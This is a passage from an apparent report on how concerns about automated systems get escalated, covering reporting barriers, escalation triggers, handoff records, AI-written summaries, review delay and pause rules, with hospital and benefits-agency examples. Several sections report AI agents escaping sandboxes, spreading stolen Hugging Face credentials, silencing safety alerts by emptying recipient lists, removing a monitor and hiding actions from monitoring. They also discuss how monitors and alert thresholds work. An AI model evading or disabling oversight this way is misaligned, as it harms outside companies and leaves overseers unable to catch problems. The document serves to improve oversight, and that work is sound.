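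Experiments also suggest that people are reluctant to pass on bad news. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Rosen and Tesser found that students who had learned of a message for someone else were more willing to pass on its content when the news was good. How much this matters at work is less clear. In the survey by Jones and colleagues, only 2 per cent of nurses held back calls because they feared others would criticise their care, and 10 per cent because they feared hearing that the patient was not sick enough. People may understate such fears in a questionnaire, but on these figures the habit of going through the covering doctor accounts for far more missed calls than fear does.

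People can also learn to keep quiet when their earlier reports go unanswered. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006), in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia about reporting errors and accidents. The most common barrier was lack of feedback, cited by 58 per cent of the doctors and 62 per cent of the nurses. Both groups were least likely to report near misses and harms that develop slowly, such as pressure sores. Reporting a past accident is less urgent than calling for help with a patient, so the results may not carry over fully. They do fit the case of the reviewer at the benefits agency, who wrote that four-weekly pay was wrong "again" and has little reason to send a third email if nobody answers this time either.

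The right remedy depends on which explanation applies. Clearer criteria would help staff who are unsure what qualifies, but in Melbourne most staff already knew that their patient did. They needed a rule that made it normal to call without first asking the covering doctor. Staff who have stopped reporting because nobody answers need to receive replies to their reports.

### Escalation triggers

An escalation trigger specifies in writing who must be told about a given observation, and usually how soon. Severity-based triggers send more serious observations to more senior people, and send them faster. At the benefits agency, a reviewer might correct a single wrongful rejection herself, report three with the same cause to the owner of the rule that day, and telephone the official who can suspend the rule as soon as the estimate passes 100 claims a week. She would not have to decide whether the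 matter was worth the official's time.

There is some evidence that such rules increase reporting. *Use of medical emergency team responses to reduce hospital cardiopulmonary arrests* (DeVita, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2004) compared the periods before and after a Pittsburgh hospital introduced objective criteria for calling its emergency team. Calls rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 admissions, while cardiac arrests fell from 6.5 to 5.4. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes over the same years could explain some of the fall in arrests, though they are less likely to explain the near doubling of calls.

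In its August report, OpenAI said it was developing a framework of severity-based triggers for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. Its three examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or separate runs, and getting around another company's security controls. The framework will specify which behaviours require escalation and the response to each level of severity, and it will apply to what employees notice as well as what monitors flag. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, already page staff at any hour, who may end the experiment.

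The first two examples match what OpenAI's staff saw in May. OpenAI chose them after the incident, so the match doesn't prove that the list will cover the next one. The wording is useful because it covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Under this wording, that would have required escalation more than two weeks before any attempt succeeded.

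Counting attempts also produces many more flags, which is the main objection to low thresholds. Suppose a more sensitive version of the monitor in the earlier example catches 99 of the 100 problems but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions. It raises about 10,100 flags, of which fewer than 1 per cent are real. A reviewer who reads 50 flags at random now finds one problem in every two batches, about one-eighth as many as before, even though the monitor detects four more problems.

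Hospitals can tolerate many needless calls, because each takes a team only a short visit to a ward. Software can handle far more. After finding that its models had reached outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. The first scan looked for crude signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. The threshold could be this low because Claude could read the flagged transcripts, which no human team could have done. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but like OpenAI's replay of the July activity, it was tested only on incidents already known to the company. An earlier search had missed the fourth incident because it left out the relevant transcripts, so a lower threshold would not have caught it.

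Human reviewers remain the bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, reviewers who handle 50 a week would need years to clear them, although they accept that a company could speed up in an emergency. Severity levels are meant to reduce this load by paging reviewers only for the worst alerts and leaving the rest in a slower queue. This works only if someone judges severity correctly before anyone has investigated, which is difficult in the cases that matter here. For example, in OpenAI's hacking tests, a trigger for "attempted boundary circumvention" will fire constantly unless it distinguishes the practice target from the sandbox's own boundary.

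A trigger is easier to define by what somebody saw than by how much harm might result. For example, a junior staff member can confirm in minutes that an agent without internet access has reached the internet, without having to explain what the agent was trying to do. Repetition can also be a trigger. A rule might leave the first stray note between agents in the slow queue but send the tenth to a person, even if each note scores as trivial on its own.

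## What happens to context and evidence on the way

An escalation trigger can get a concern to the right person, but that person usually receives someone else's summary of it. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, call this effect *uncertainty absorption*. Someone draws an inference from evidence and passes it on without the evidence or any doubts. The recipient can disbelieve the inference but can seldom check it. People close to the evidence, whatever their rank, therefore determine much of what an organisation accepts as true.

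### One concern, rewritten three times

Suppose the reviewer at the benefits agency had written a full note to her team leader:

> "The income check treats two four-weekly payments in one calendar month as a doubled salary. I found this in 9 of the 50 rejections I read this week, and I've attached the claims and payroll records as they stood before I corrected anything. That suggests about 360 wrongful rejections a week, but it could be 200 or 600. This may also be an unusually bad month, because many employers paid on the 1st and the 29th. I haven't seen the code, so the cause is my best guess. I reported the same thing in March. Two of the nine have rent due on Friday."

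The team leader tells the service manager, "The software is wrongly rejecting about 360 claims a week because it misreads four-weekly pay." From this, the manager can't tell how far to trust the figure, whether the problem will shrink by itself next month, or whether the engineers should look for a different cause. He can't check because he doesn't have the attachments.

The manager writes in his monthly report: "Income check: known issue with some four-weekly paid claimants. With supplier." The director cannot decide from this whether to suspend the check, because the report no longer says how many claimants are affected. She also cannot tell whether anyone needs an emergency payment, because it mentions neither the rejections nor the rent. "Known issue" sounds reassuring, but the agency has known about the problem since March and has not fixed it.

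The official who can switch the check off sees the concern on her dashboard only as "Income check: amber." A slow server might produce the same colour, so all she can decide from this is whether to ask someone about it.

Each writer could defend their version as a fair summary of the one before. Most of the doubts disappeared at the first step, and the later writers could not restore them because they had never seen them. Losing doubts can exaggerate a concern as well as understate it. If the official had heard only "about 360 a week" and suspended the check, and the next month's figure was 30, she would probably trust the reviewer less, even though the reviewer had warned that the earlier month might be unusual.

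Organisations have to condense some of the evidence they pass on. An official responsible for forty automated checks cannot read forty full notes a week, and a coloured label is a reasonable way to show her where to look. The label becomes a problem when she can't use it to find the original note.

### Evidence, reasons, confidence and pattern

The note lost several things during escalation, including the raw evidence, and each loss needs a different fix. Jarmak points out that a reviewer can look ineffective when the interface has hidden the evidence she needed, and that in a large codebase this evidence doesn't exist unless the system records it. An organisation therefore has to decide what to keep before it knows which cases will matter. Without the original records, later readers can't answer questions that the first reader didn't think of.

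Evidence can also arrive without an explanation of why it matters. A technician who has never heard of four-weekly pay may see two payments in one month on a man's payroll record and conclude that he earns a good salary. Sending the technician more payroll records would not help, but one sentence of explanation would. The OpenAI leaders who found the significance of the agents' messages "not apparent" may have lacked a similar explanation.

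The degree of confidence is easy to lose because people are often reluctant to state it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* explains that some experts think it wrong to be explicit about their uncertainty, since a stated probability seems more precise than their knowledge. Even weather forecasters, who routinely publish a percentage chance of rain, sometimes tell the public less than they know. Decision-makers who don't hear how strong the evidence is have to guess, and may guess wrong. One overall rating isn't enough either, because the benefits reviewer is certain about the nine claims, fairly unsure about the weekly total, and guessing about the code.

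Finally, a report can lose the pattern that connects a case with others. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan discusses the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Shuttles came back from every mission with anomalies on many parts, so eroded seals and falling foam did not seem as dangerous at the time as they did afterwards. The presidential commission on Challenger showed that it mattered greatly which flights people compared. Seals had shown heat damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, but on every colder one. Engineers who looked only at the damaged flights could not easily see this, because they left out the 17 warmer launches without damage. A report about a pattern therefore has to include the cases where nothing went wrong.

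### Structured handoffs between hospital doctors

When doctors change shifts, the one leaving briefs the one arriving about each patient, and important details often go missing. Hospitals have tested whether giving these conversations a fixed structure prevents these losses. One such structure, I-PASS, is named after what the briefing should cover: illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness (including plans for what might go wrong), and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

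*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) describes the introduction of the scheme on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Residents (doctors in specialist training) attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play. Senior doctors observed their handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals added the I-PASS headings to their written handoff documents. The researchers compared six months before the change with the same six months a year later, after the change.

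To count errors, a research nurse at each hospital reviewed the ward's medical records, orders and incident reports, the ward nurses' observations and a daily survey of residents. Two doctors then classified each suspected error without knowing which period it came from. They agreed about 70 per cent of the time, only moderately better than chance, and settled the rest by discussion.

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Injuries caused by errors fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Injuries from treatment without error, which better handoffs should not affect, hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the nurses had just searched less carefully in the second period, because they would then have found fewer injuries of both kinds.

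The study had no comparison group, however, so other changes at the hospitals could explain part of the improvement, and the nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in. Oddly, errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, which seems too large a drop to come from better handoffs alone, while medication errors, about half of the original total, barely changed. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but the overall error rate fell significantly at only six. The hospitals also introduced the headings, training, feedback and repeating back together, so nobody can say which of them made the difference.

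Later studies mostly confirm that the I-PASS scheme improves what doctors pass on. The largest, by Starmer and colleagues in 2023, covered 32 hospitals and found that harmful events linked to handoffs fell by 47 per cent, but it relied on reports from the residents, who knew about the programme. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* found that every element of the handoff improved at a teaching hospital in Sudan. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found eight of nine elements still better after 18 months. It found no significant change in readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections, though these have many causes besides a poor handoff.

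Getting staff to keep using the I-PASS handoff scheme is harder. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the scheme's most evident limitation and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 per cent and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* says it is still worth asking whether the scheme lasts among experienced doctors, who have had longer to form their own habits.

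These results apply only partly to the oversight of automated systems. An arriving doctor expects a handoff, knows the vocabulary and is about to take over the patient. An official who receives a concern about software may not be expecting it, may not know what a four-weekly payroll is, and may have reasons to hope that the concern is wrong. A shared structure can give the official missing information, but it cannot make the official want that information.

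### What nurses added to an AI system's warnings

A person who passes on a concern can also add to it. In 2018, Duke University Hospital began using Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system that estimates which emergency patients have or will soon develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its warnings went to a nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, who watched the system's display and telephoned the emergency doctor treating any patient at high risk. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how this worked in practice, based on interviews with the staff and observation of their work.

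The system rated a patient's risk but did not explain the rating, so nurses looked through the patient's chart before they called the doctor. This prepared them to discuss the patient's condition and gave them some idea whether the doctor was already dealing with it. They learned when to call and how to phrase a warning so that it did not sound like a nurse from another department telling a doctor how to do his job. They also tracked whether treatment followed. Elish and Watkins call this repair work and found that much of it was invisible to the institution that depended on it.

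The nurses were also absorbing uncertainty, since the doctor heard their reading of the chart. But he could ask a nurse why she was worried and how sure she was, which he could not have learned from a risk score. A hospital that sent the alerts directly to doctors' phones would save the nurses' time and lose those answers. The study describes what the nurses did but does not measure whether patients benefited.

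Studies of newer systems have measured outcomes. In two emergency departments in San Diego, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) evaluated a sepsis model whose alert went to the patient's nurse and listed the measurements that contributed most to the score. In-hospital deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, but this was another before-and-after comparison. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) evaluated a system at Stanford that alerted a patient's nurse and doctor together and prompted them to confer. They compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should otherwise have been similar. Emergencies such as transfers to intensive care were about 10 percentage points less common just above the threshold, although the true difference could be from 1 to 20 points. Both studies tested the alert together with the conversation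 around it, so nobody yet knows how much of the benefit came from the conversation.

### AI-written summaries of flagged cases

AI developers now have software do some of this preparatory work. At Anthropic, the AI system that filters flagged transcripts also summarises them. If a transcript takes an hour to read and its summary takes two minutes, a reviewer who reads only the summaries can look at thirty times as many cases. A summary can also explain technical steps that a reviewer could not have followed in the original.

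A summary of a flagged case draws partly on text from the system under suspicion, and it may adopt that system's description of its own behaviour. For example, "The agent saved notes in a shared folder to avoid repeating work" could accurately summarise a transcript in which an agent broke a rule against contacting other agents. The transcript may also contain text that works as an instruction to the summariser. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many AI systems do not reliably distinguish the material they process from the commands they should follow.

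Kasneci and Kasneci also describe "uncertainty laundering", a form of uncertainty absorption in which a weakly supported output becomes a polished document that no longer shows how weak the support was. Citations don't necessarily prevent this, because a reader may trust a claim that cites a source even when the source doesn't support it. Their paper is a perspective piece and includes no measurements of how often this happens.

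Two studies from 2025 offer some evidence from other fields. Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 AI-written summaries of scientific texts against the originals. Compared with summaries written by experts, the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of turning a limited finding into a broad generalisation. Asking the models to be accurate made them overgeneralise more.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had doctors check 450 clinical notes that an AI model had written from transcripts of consultations. The model invented something in 1.5 per cent of the sentences it wrote and left out 3.5 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. The doctors classed 84 of the inventions and 286 of the omissions as major, which is more than one major omission for every two notes. The study tried different prompts, including some that worked badly, so a well-tuned system would do better. Omissions are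 still the greater worry for oversight, because a reader can check a suspicious sentence against the original but has no reason to look for something the summary never mentions.

Neither study tested summaries of AI agents' behaviour, and current models may perform differently. A company such as Anthropic could test its own summaries by giving some reviewers the summaries and others the full transcripts of the same cases, then comparing their decisions. That would be more useful than asking whether a summary reads well, because summaries that omit something important may read best.

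Until such results exist, reviewers should have easy access to the original and open it in a random share of cases, including ones where the summary looks harmless. Otherwise, after good experiences with summaries, they will stop checking. Kasneci and Kasneci call this calibration debt, meaning that people come to rely on a system faster than the evidence for it justifies. The summary should also never replace the transcript in storage, because details deleted in a rewrite can't be recovered. Jarmak similarly advises keeping an unalterable original of an AI agent's memory and storing any condensed version separately, with a note of where it came from.

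### A record that a decision-maker can act on

A handoff record should let its reader make a decision without first having to reconstruct the case. For the benefits agency, it might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The income check counts two four-weekly payments in one month as a doubled salary. |
| Evidence | Nine wrongly rejected claims, saved as they stood before correction. The other 41 rejections in the sample were right. |
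| Why it matters | All nine people qualify for support. Two have rent due on Friday. |
| Confidence | Certain about the nine. Probably 200 to 600 cases a week, perhaps fewer next month. The cause is a guess. |
| Related cases | The reviewer reported the same fault in March, and the supplier closed the ticket. |
| Decision needed | Should the agency hold all rejections of people on four-weekly pay? The head of housing support needs to decide by noon on Thursday. |
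| Receiver's restatement | The head of housing support writes in her own words what she has understood and what she will do. |

The first five entries preserve information that a summary tends to lose. The claim and the evidence are separate so that a reader can accept the nine cases and still doubt the explanation. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that AI systems presenting evidence make the same separation and also show the exact passages used, the date of each source, and any sources that disagree. The 41 correct rejections belong in the record for the same reason as the shuttle's undamaged flights, because without them a reader can't tell whether the nine errors came from fifty cases or five thousand.

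Reviewers can easily forget to request a decision, since they tend to assume that the need for one is obvious from the problem. The request gives the official a narrower option to consider than switching off the whole check. She may choose another course, but she will know that the record was sent to her for a decision and not just for information.

The restatement comes from I-PASS. If the official writes "nine claims need correcting", the reviewer can see that the official has misunderstood the message, which a button marked "acknowledged" would not have revealed. Where an AI system has drafted the record, a person should still write the restatement and the entry on why the matter is important, at least until somebody has tested the drafts.

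All this takes time to write and read. In the I-PASS study, handoffs took about as long after the change as before it (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4), and residents spent no more time on the written documents. But those residents were already handing over every patient. A reviewer who now sends a one-line email would certainly spend longer on the record above, perhaps twenty minutes. If the form is too much trouble, she may not report the problem at all, which would be worse than sending a short email.

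The amount of work depends on how many records people have to write. Not every flag needs its own record, and nine rejections with the same cause need only one between them. Software can fill in the claim numbers, save the original files and search for earlier reports, leaving a few sentences that only the person making the record can write. The form should accept "Not known" as an entry, because people will invent an answer if they are required to give one.

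Readers don't need to go through the whole record. An official can begin with the claim, the confidence in it and the decision needed, which take less than a minute to read, and open the evidence if she doubts them. The rest is mainly for the people who have to check the claim or repair the software, and for anyone who later asks why the agency acted as it did.

In an emergency, the reviewer should telephone the official first and write the record afterwards. She can quickly explain what she saw, how sure she is and what she wants done, and the official can repeat it back to her.

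## Delay, and whether the process runs on while a concern is pending

A complete and accurate record is no use to an official who opens it after the wrong payments have gone out. A concern prevents harm only if

> noticing + triage + escalation + decision + execution < time until harm

Both sides start when the process begins to go wrong. The right side ends at the last moment when stopping would still help, which is often before the harm occurs. The left side includes execution because the process keeps running until somebody carries out the order to stop it.

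### A slow process and a fast one

Suppose the benefits agency in the invented case also uses software to recalculate everyone's housing payment on the 20th of each month. Claimants receive the money on the 30th, but the agency sends its payment file to the bank on the 27th. After that, nobody can correct a payment before it arrives, so the overseers have seven days to find and fix an error.

The reviewer reads her weekly sample three days after the calculation. Her team leader takes a day to sort her report from the others, and the report takes another day to reach the head of housing support, who decides within two days. The engineers then need a day to correct the file. The whole process takes eight days, so the wrong payments go out, although nobody in the chain was especially slow. Moving the reviewer's sample to the day after the calculation would save two days and be easier than pressing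 everyone to work faster. If the concern still arrives too late, the agency has most of a month to fix the fault before the next calculation.

Software agents leave much less time. During the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents uploaded a rigged dataset at 04:35 UTC on 11 July. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face server opened it and returned its own internal settings. By 05:04, agents had posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board, where other agents could pick them up. Anyone trying to keep those credentials from spreading had 26 minutes after the server returned its settings.

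OpenAI's response to the September escape gives an idea of how fast its overseers have worked since. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* reports the times from OpenAI's account. An agent in training got an answer from an outside chatbot at 09:50 on 20 September. The monitoring system raised a top-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. At that pace, 15 of July's 26 minutes would have passed before anyone began to consider what to do, leaving 11 to decide and to stop the run. In September, deciding and stopping the run took until 12:34, nearly two and a half hours after the alert was acknowledged.

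Raising the alert earlier would help more than responding to it faster. In OpenAI's replay of the July activity, the monitors raised an alert more than a day before the point of the breach because they reacted to the agents' escape from the sandbox. An organisation that waits for signs of an attack may have only minutes to respond. But a late stop can still limit the damage. The agents took up to 13 hours to get from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers, and stopping them at any point in between would have spared Hugging Face some of the damage.

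### Why busy reviewers cause long delays

Much of the delay in a chain comes from waiting for someone to become free. Suppose a reviewer can clear ten cases an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

> 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both measured in cases per hour. At 8 arrivals an hour, a case takes 30 minutes. At 9.5 it takes 2 hours, and at 9.9 it takes 10. The review itself lasts six minutes on average throughout, and the rest is waiting. Between 8 and 9.5 arrivals, the workload rises by less than a fifth and the delay quadruples.

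This happens because the reviewer can clear the backlog from a busy spell only in her spare time. At 8 arrivals an hour she has about twelve spare minutes in each hour, but at 9.5 she has three, so a backlog from the morning can last all afternoon. If a manager sees the twelve minutes as waste and fills them with more cases, the delay will grow.

The formula assumes one reviewer who never takes a break and handles cases in order of arrival. Cases must arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and review times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The formula gives a long-run average, which exists only while the arrival rate stays below capacity. At 12 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows by two cases every hour.

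Real waits can be shorter or longer than in this model. If every review took exactly six minutes, the waiting time would halve. But one fault can set off dozens of flags at once, so flags often come in bursts, which make waits longer. Either way, waits still rise steeply near full capacity.

The same steepness means that modest improvements can save a lot of time. Grouping duplicate flags so that arrivals fall from 9.5 to 8 an hour cuts the delay by three-quarters. If two reviewers each receive 9.5 cases an hour, a case takes 2 hours with separate queues but only about one hour with a shared queue, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog.

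Taking urgent cases first helps even more, provided the reviewer knows which cases are urgent. If one of the 9.5 cases each hour is urgent and the reviewer always turns to it next, that case takes about 12 minutes on average instead of 2 hours. The other cases take only about 13 minutes longer.

### How urgency gets lost

Often nobody writes down the deadline. The benefits reviewer's email did not mention that two of the claimants had rent due on Friday. The supplier's technician had no reason to open it before the other tickets in his queue, and he could not have learned from it that Monday was too late.

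A deadline can also start from the wrong moment. If the team leader, the service manager and the supplier each promise to respond within five working days of receiving a report, all three can keep their promise and the concern can still take three weeks. With one deadline for the whole chain, such as noon on the 27th, the supplier would see how little time was left. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents often run from when an organisation becomes aware of them, and the delay before that can be long. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Australian authorities learned only in September that an agent had bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal in June.

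A 30-minute response limit that starts when responders receive an alert may also never start, because the alert may not reach them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a case in which a researcher told an agent not to post anything in Slack, the company's messaging service. The agent eventually applied this instruction to safety alerts too, and a second agent working for it emptied the alerts' recipient lists. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them.

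Finally, a severity level may ignore how soon the harm will occur. A scale that ranks concerns only by the size of the harm will put an error that underpays 5,000 people in three weeks above one that will get a family evicted tomorrow. The larger error matters more, but there is time to deal with the eviction first. OpenAI's top level, P0, is the only one that pages its security team immediately, and OpenAI did not assign it to the Slack case or to another in which an agent removed a monitor from a piece of software. A lower rating is defensible, since neither agent was attacking anything. But while a monitor is off or its alerts reach no one, staff will be slower to notice the next problem, which may be worse. A concern therefore needs two labels, one for how bad the harm would be and one for when it becomes too late to prevent it.

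### What the process does in the meantime

Even with a clear deadline, an answer may come late. A *pause rule* sets whether the process keeps running or stops while a concern awaits a decision, and so determines who bears the consequences of the delay.

Most commonly, the process runs until someone orders it to stop. This works well when the potential harm is small or easy to reverse, such as a delayed letter. But a decision-maker who does nothing has in effect decided to continue, without having to give reasons or even read the report. OpenAI's hacking tests ran this way in June, when on-call staff saw no need to stop them.

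The opposite rule stops the process until someone clears it, as the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches does. A slow answer then harms whoever depends on the process. Their complaints push the decision-maker to reply, but can also lead to a careless clearance.

Slowing the process down is a compromise between stopping it and letting it run. If the benefits software issued 1,000 rejections a week instead of 2,000, an unresolved fault would do about half the damage each week, and reviewers could check a larger share of the rejections. This works when harm grows with volume, but it is much less useful against an agent that could do serious damage with a single stolen password.

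An organisation can also stop only the affected cases. The handoff record in the benefits example included a proposal to hold rejections of people on four-weekly pay, while everyone else would get their decision as usual. This approach depends on knowing which cases are affected, and the reviewer had marked her explanation as a guess. If the software also miscounts fortnightly pay, the agency will hold some of the faulty rejections and send out the rest.

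When the cause is uncertain, it is safer to stop more than seems necessary and then release cases as people clear them. OpenAI did something similar after the July intrusion. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes pausing research use of its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then examining each workload separately to see whether it could resume.

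The right rule can also differ between decisions made by the same system. Holding an approval leaves someone who qualifies without money, while holding a rejection does little harm to someone who doesn't qualify, though they wait longer for a decision they could appeal. If the agency doubts its software, it could hold the rejections and let the approvals through, which would be better than switching the whole system off.

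### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple test is to pause if

> p·L > (1 − p)·C

Here *p* is the chance that the concern is right, *L* is the harm that pausing would avoid, and *C* is the cost of a needless pause. Suppose an alert has a 5 per cent chance of being right, a pause would avoid £1,000,000 of harm, and a needless pause costs £20,000. The left side is £50,000 and the right side is £19,000, so the organisation should pause, even though 19 out of 20 such alerts are false.

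With these costs, pausing is worthwhile whenever *p* is above C / (L + C), or about 2 per cent. Whether to pause therefore depends on the monitor's threshold. If the organisation sets it so sensitively that only 1 per cent of flags are right, the two sides become £10,000 and £19,800, and the organisation should let the process run while somebody looks into the flag.

*L* is easy to get wrong because it covers only the harm that would occur between now and the time someone would otherwise decide, minus any harm the pause itself causes when the concern is right. If a fault will affect payments on the 27th and the official will decide on the 22nd, pausing on the 21st avoids no harm, however serious the fault. If harm is 26 minutes away and a decision takes two hours, *L* is close to the full harm. The case for pausing automatically is therefore stronger when the chain is slow.

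A needless pause hurts the company that runs the process, but a missed problem may hurt others, such as claimants or another company like Hugging Face. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore set *L* too low. Because *p* is usually a guess, the test is most useful for finding how wrong the guess would have to be to change the answer.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a pause rule for its own research. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity."

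Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes separate half-hour limits for the alert and the response. A run could therefore comply with both limits and continue for an hour after the monitors first detected something. That would be soon enough to stop an agent that needs a day to turn an escape into an attack, but not one that passes on stolen credentials within 26 minutes.

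The August rule's main advance is that it settles what happens when people are unsure. On 27 June, the run continued after the port-sweep alert. Under the August rule, the run would have stopped if the monitoring system had rated the alert as severe and responders could not show that it was false. But a port sweep during a hacking test might not have received that rating.

In August, OpenAI already required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and its round-the-clock paging was running. According to its technical report, the company was still working on automatically terminating evaluations when nobody answers a page, and on a tool for finding and halting every evaluation of a given type. CyberScoop reported that unresolved issues would "automatically pause the work",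 but according to OpenAI's text, people would do the pausing.

The September case is the clearest public evidence of how the rule has worked since. The alert was correct and had the highest priority, so under the August wording the run should have stopped by about 10:32, but it continued for two more hours. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which relays OpenAI's report, says that an expected automatic stop failed to happen and that this caused confusion over whether the run was supposed to end.

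By September, staff apparently expected the software to stop such a run. When it didn't, they may have taken this to mean that the run was allowed to continue, or each may have assumed that someone else was dealing with it. If this made them slower to stop the run manually, the failed automatic stop was worse than having none. The consequences were minor, since the agent sent only 18 more questions to the chatbot after its first successful test.

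OpenAI then paused its most capable models under a much stricter rule, which allowed nothing to resume until the company had confirmed the fix and tested its defences further. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on 1 October. Such a rule is only as strict as whoever decides that the process can resume, and here OpenAI itself judged that its protections were good enough. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

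OpenAI's August documents don't give the number of pages its staff received, how many ended in a pause, or how many alerts staff cleared within the half-hour. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether the late stop in September was an unlucky exception or typical of how the rule performs.

### The case against pausing by default

Stopping a process can harm the people who rely on it. If the benefits agency suspended all payments whenever a reviewer raised a concern, tenants with valid claims would miss their rent because of a fault that did not affect them. An insulin pump that shut itself off at every odd reading would leave its wearer without insulin. A needless pause in such cases can lead to injuries and evictions as well as wasted staff time, so under the test it may be better to let the process run even when the concern is fairly likely to be right.

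Pauses can also delay safety work. OpenAI says its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August a significant number of its workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment research first, which suggests that the pause had halted some of this work.

The other objection is that a 30-minute limit gives responders a reason to declare a false alarm before time runs out, because clearing the alert avoids a pause that their colleagues will complain about. Responders who have halted several expensive runs for nothing will also expect another false alarm. OpenAI's requirement that they be conclusive counters this pressure only if somebody checks. This is a prediction from the incentives, and OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm or refute it. An organisation could test it by having a second person re-examine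 a random share of cleared alerts and by recording how long each clearance took. A cluster of clearances just before the limit could suggest that responders were clearing alerts to avoid a pause.

Both objections are weaker when a pause costs little. A false alarm costs far less if a training run saves its progress often and can restart where it left off, or if a benefits system can hold one group of claims while the others go through. Engineers have to build these abilities before an alert arrives. In the example above, cutting the cost of a needless pause from £20,000 to £2,000 would make it worth pausing for an alert with only a 0.2 per cent chance of being right.

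## How a concern loses its connection to the case it is about

A concern can be recorded fully and on time and still have no effect on the decision it is relevant to. Suppose the benefits agency in the invented case has properly recorded the four-weekly pay fault. Six weeks later, an appeals officer opens the file of a man whose claim the software rejected. She sees two payments in one month, which put his income above the limit. The concern isn't in the file, because the agency files concerns by software component and claims by claimant. She has no reason to doubt the rejection, so she upholds it.

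### Where the connection breaks

For a while, the reviewer may be the only connection between the two files. She knows which claims to worry about and will tell the appeals officer if asked. When she goes on leave, her replacement takes over her inbox without that knowledge. Moving a case to another team can also break the connection, since one team's ticket number often can't be looked up in another team's software.

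Grouping duplicate reports can also break the connection. Suppose a technician marks the reviewer's latest ticket as a duplicate of the March ticket, which the supplier closed months ago. The agency now has two reports of the fault and no open ticket. Even if the March ticket were still open, the technician might not copy the new claim numbers to it, and whoever later corrects the claims would work from the old list.

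A new version of the software gives the supplier a reason to close every ticket filed against the previous version, since that code is no longer running. The new version may still contain the same income check, or a new check based on the same assumption about monthly pay.

A partial fix is harder to spot, because it is partly true to say the problem is "fixed". The agency may have corrected the nine claims in the sample but not the software. It may have corrected the software but forgotten the people already rejected. Or the supplier could have dealt with four-weekly pay but not fortnightly pay, which puts three payments into some months.

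### Test results that arrive after the patient has left

Much the same thing can happen in hospitals when a test result comes back after the patient has gone home. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge*, a paediatric study published in February 2026, opens with a child who reported pain on urinating the night before going home. The doctor on duty ordered a urine culture, but the team that discharged the child did not know about it. The laboratory found a heavy growth of *E. coli*, and nobody followed up the result. Several days later the child came back with sepsis and needed intensive care before recovering fully.

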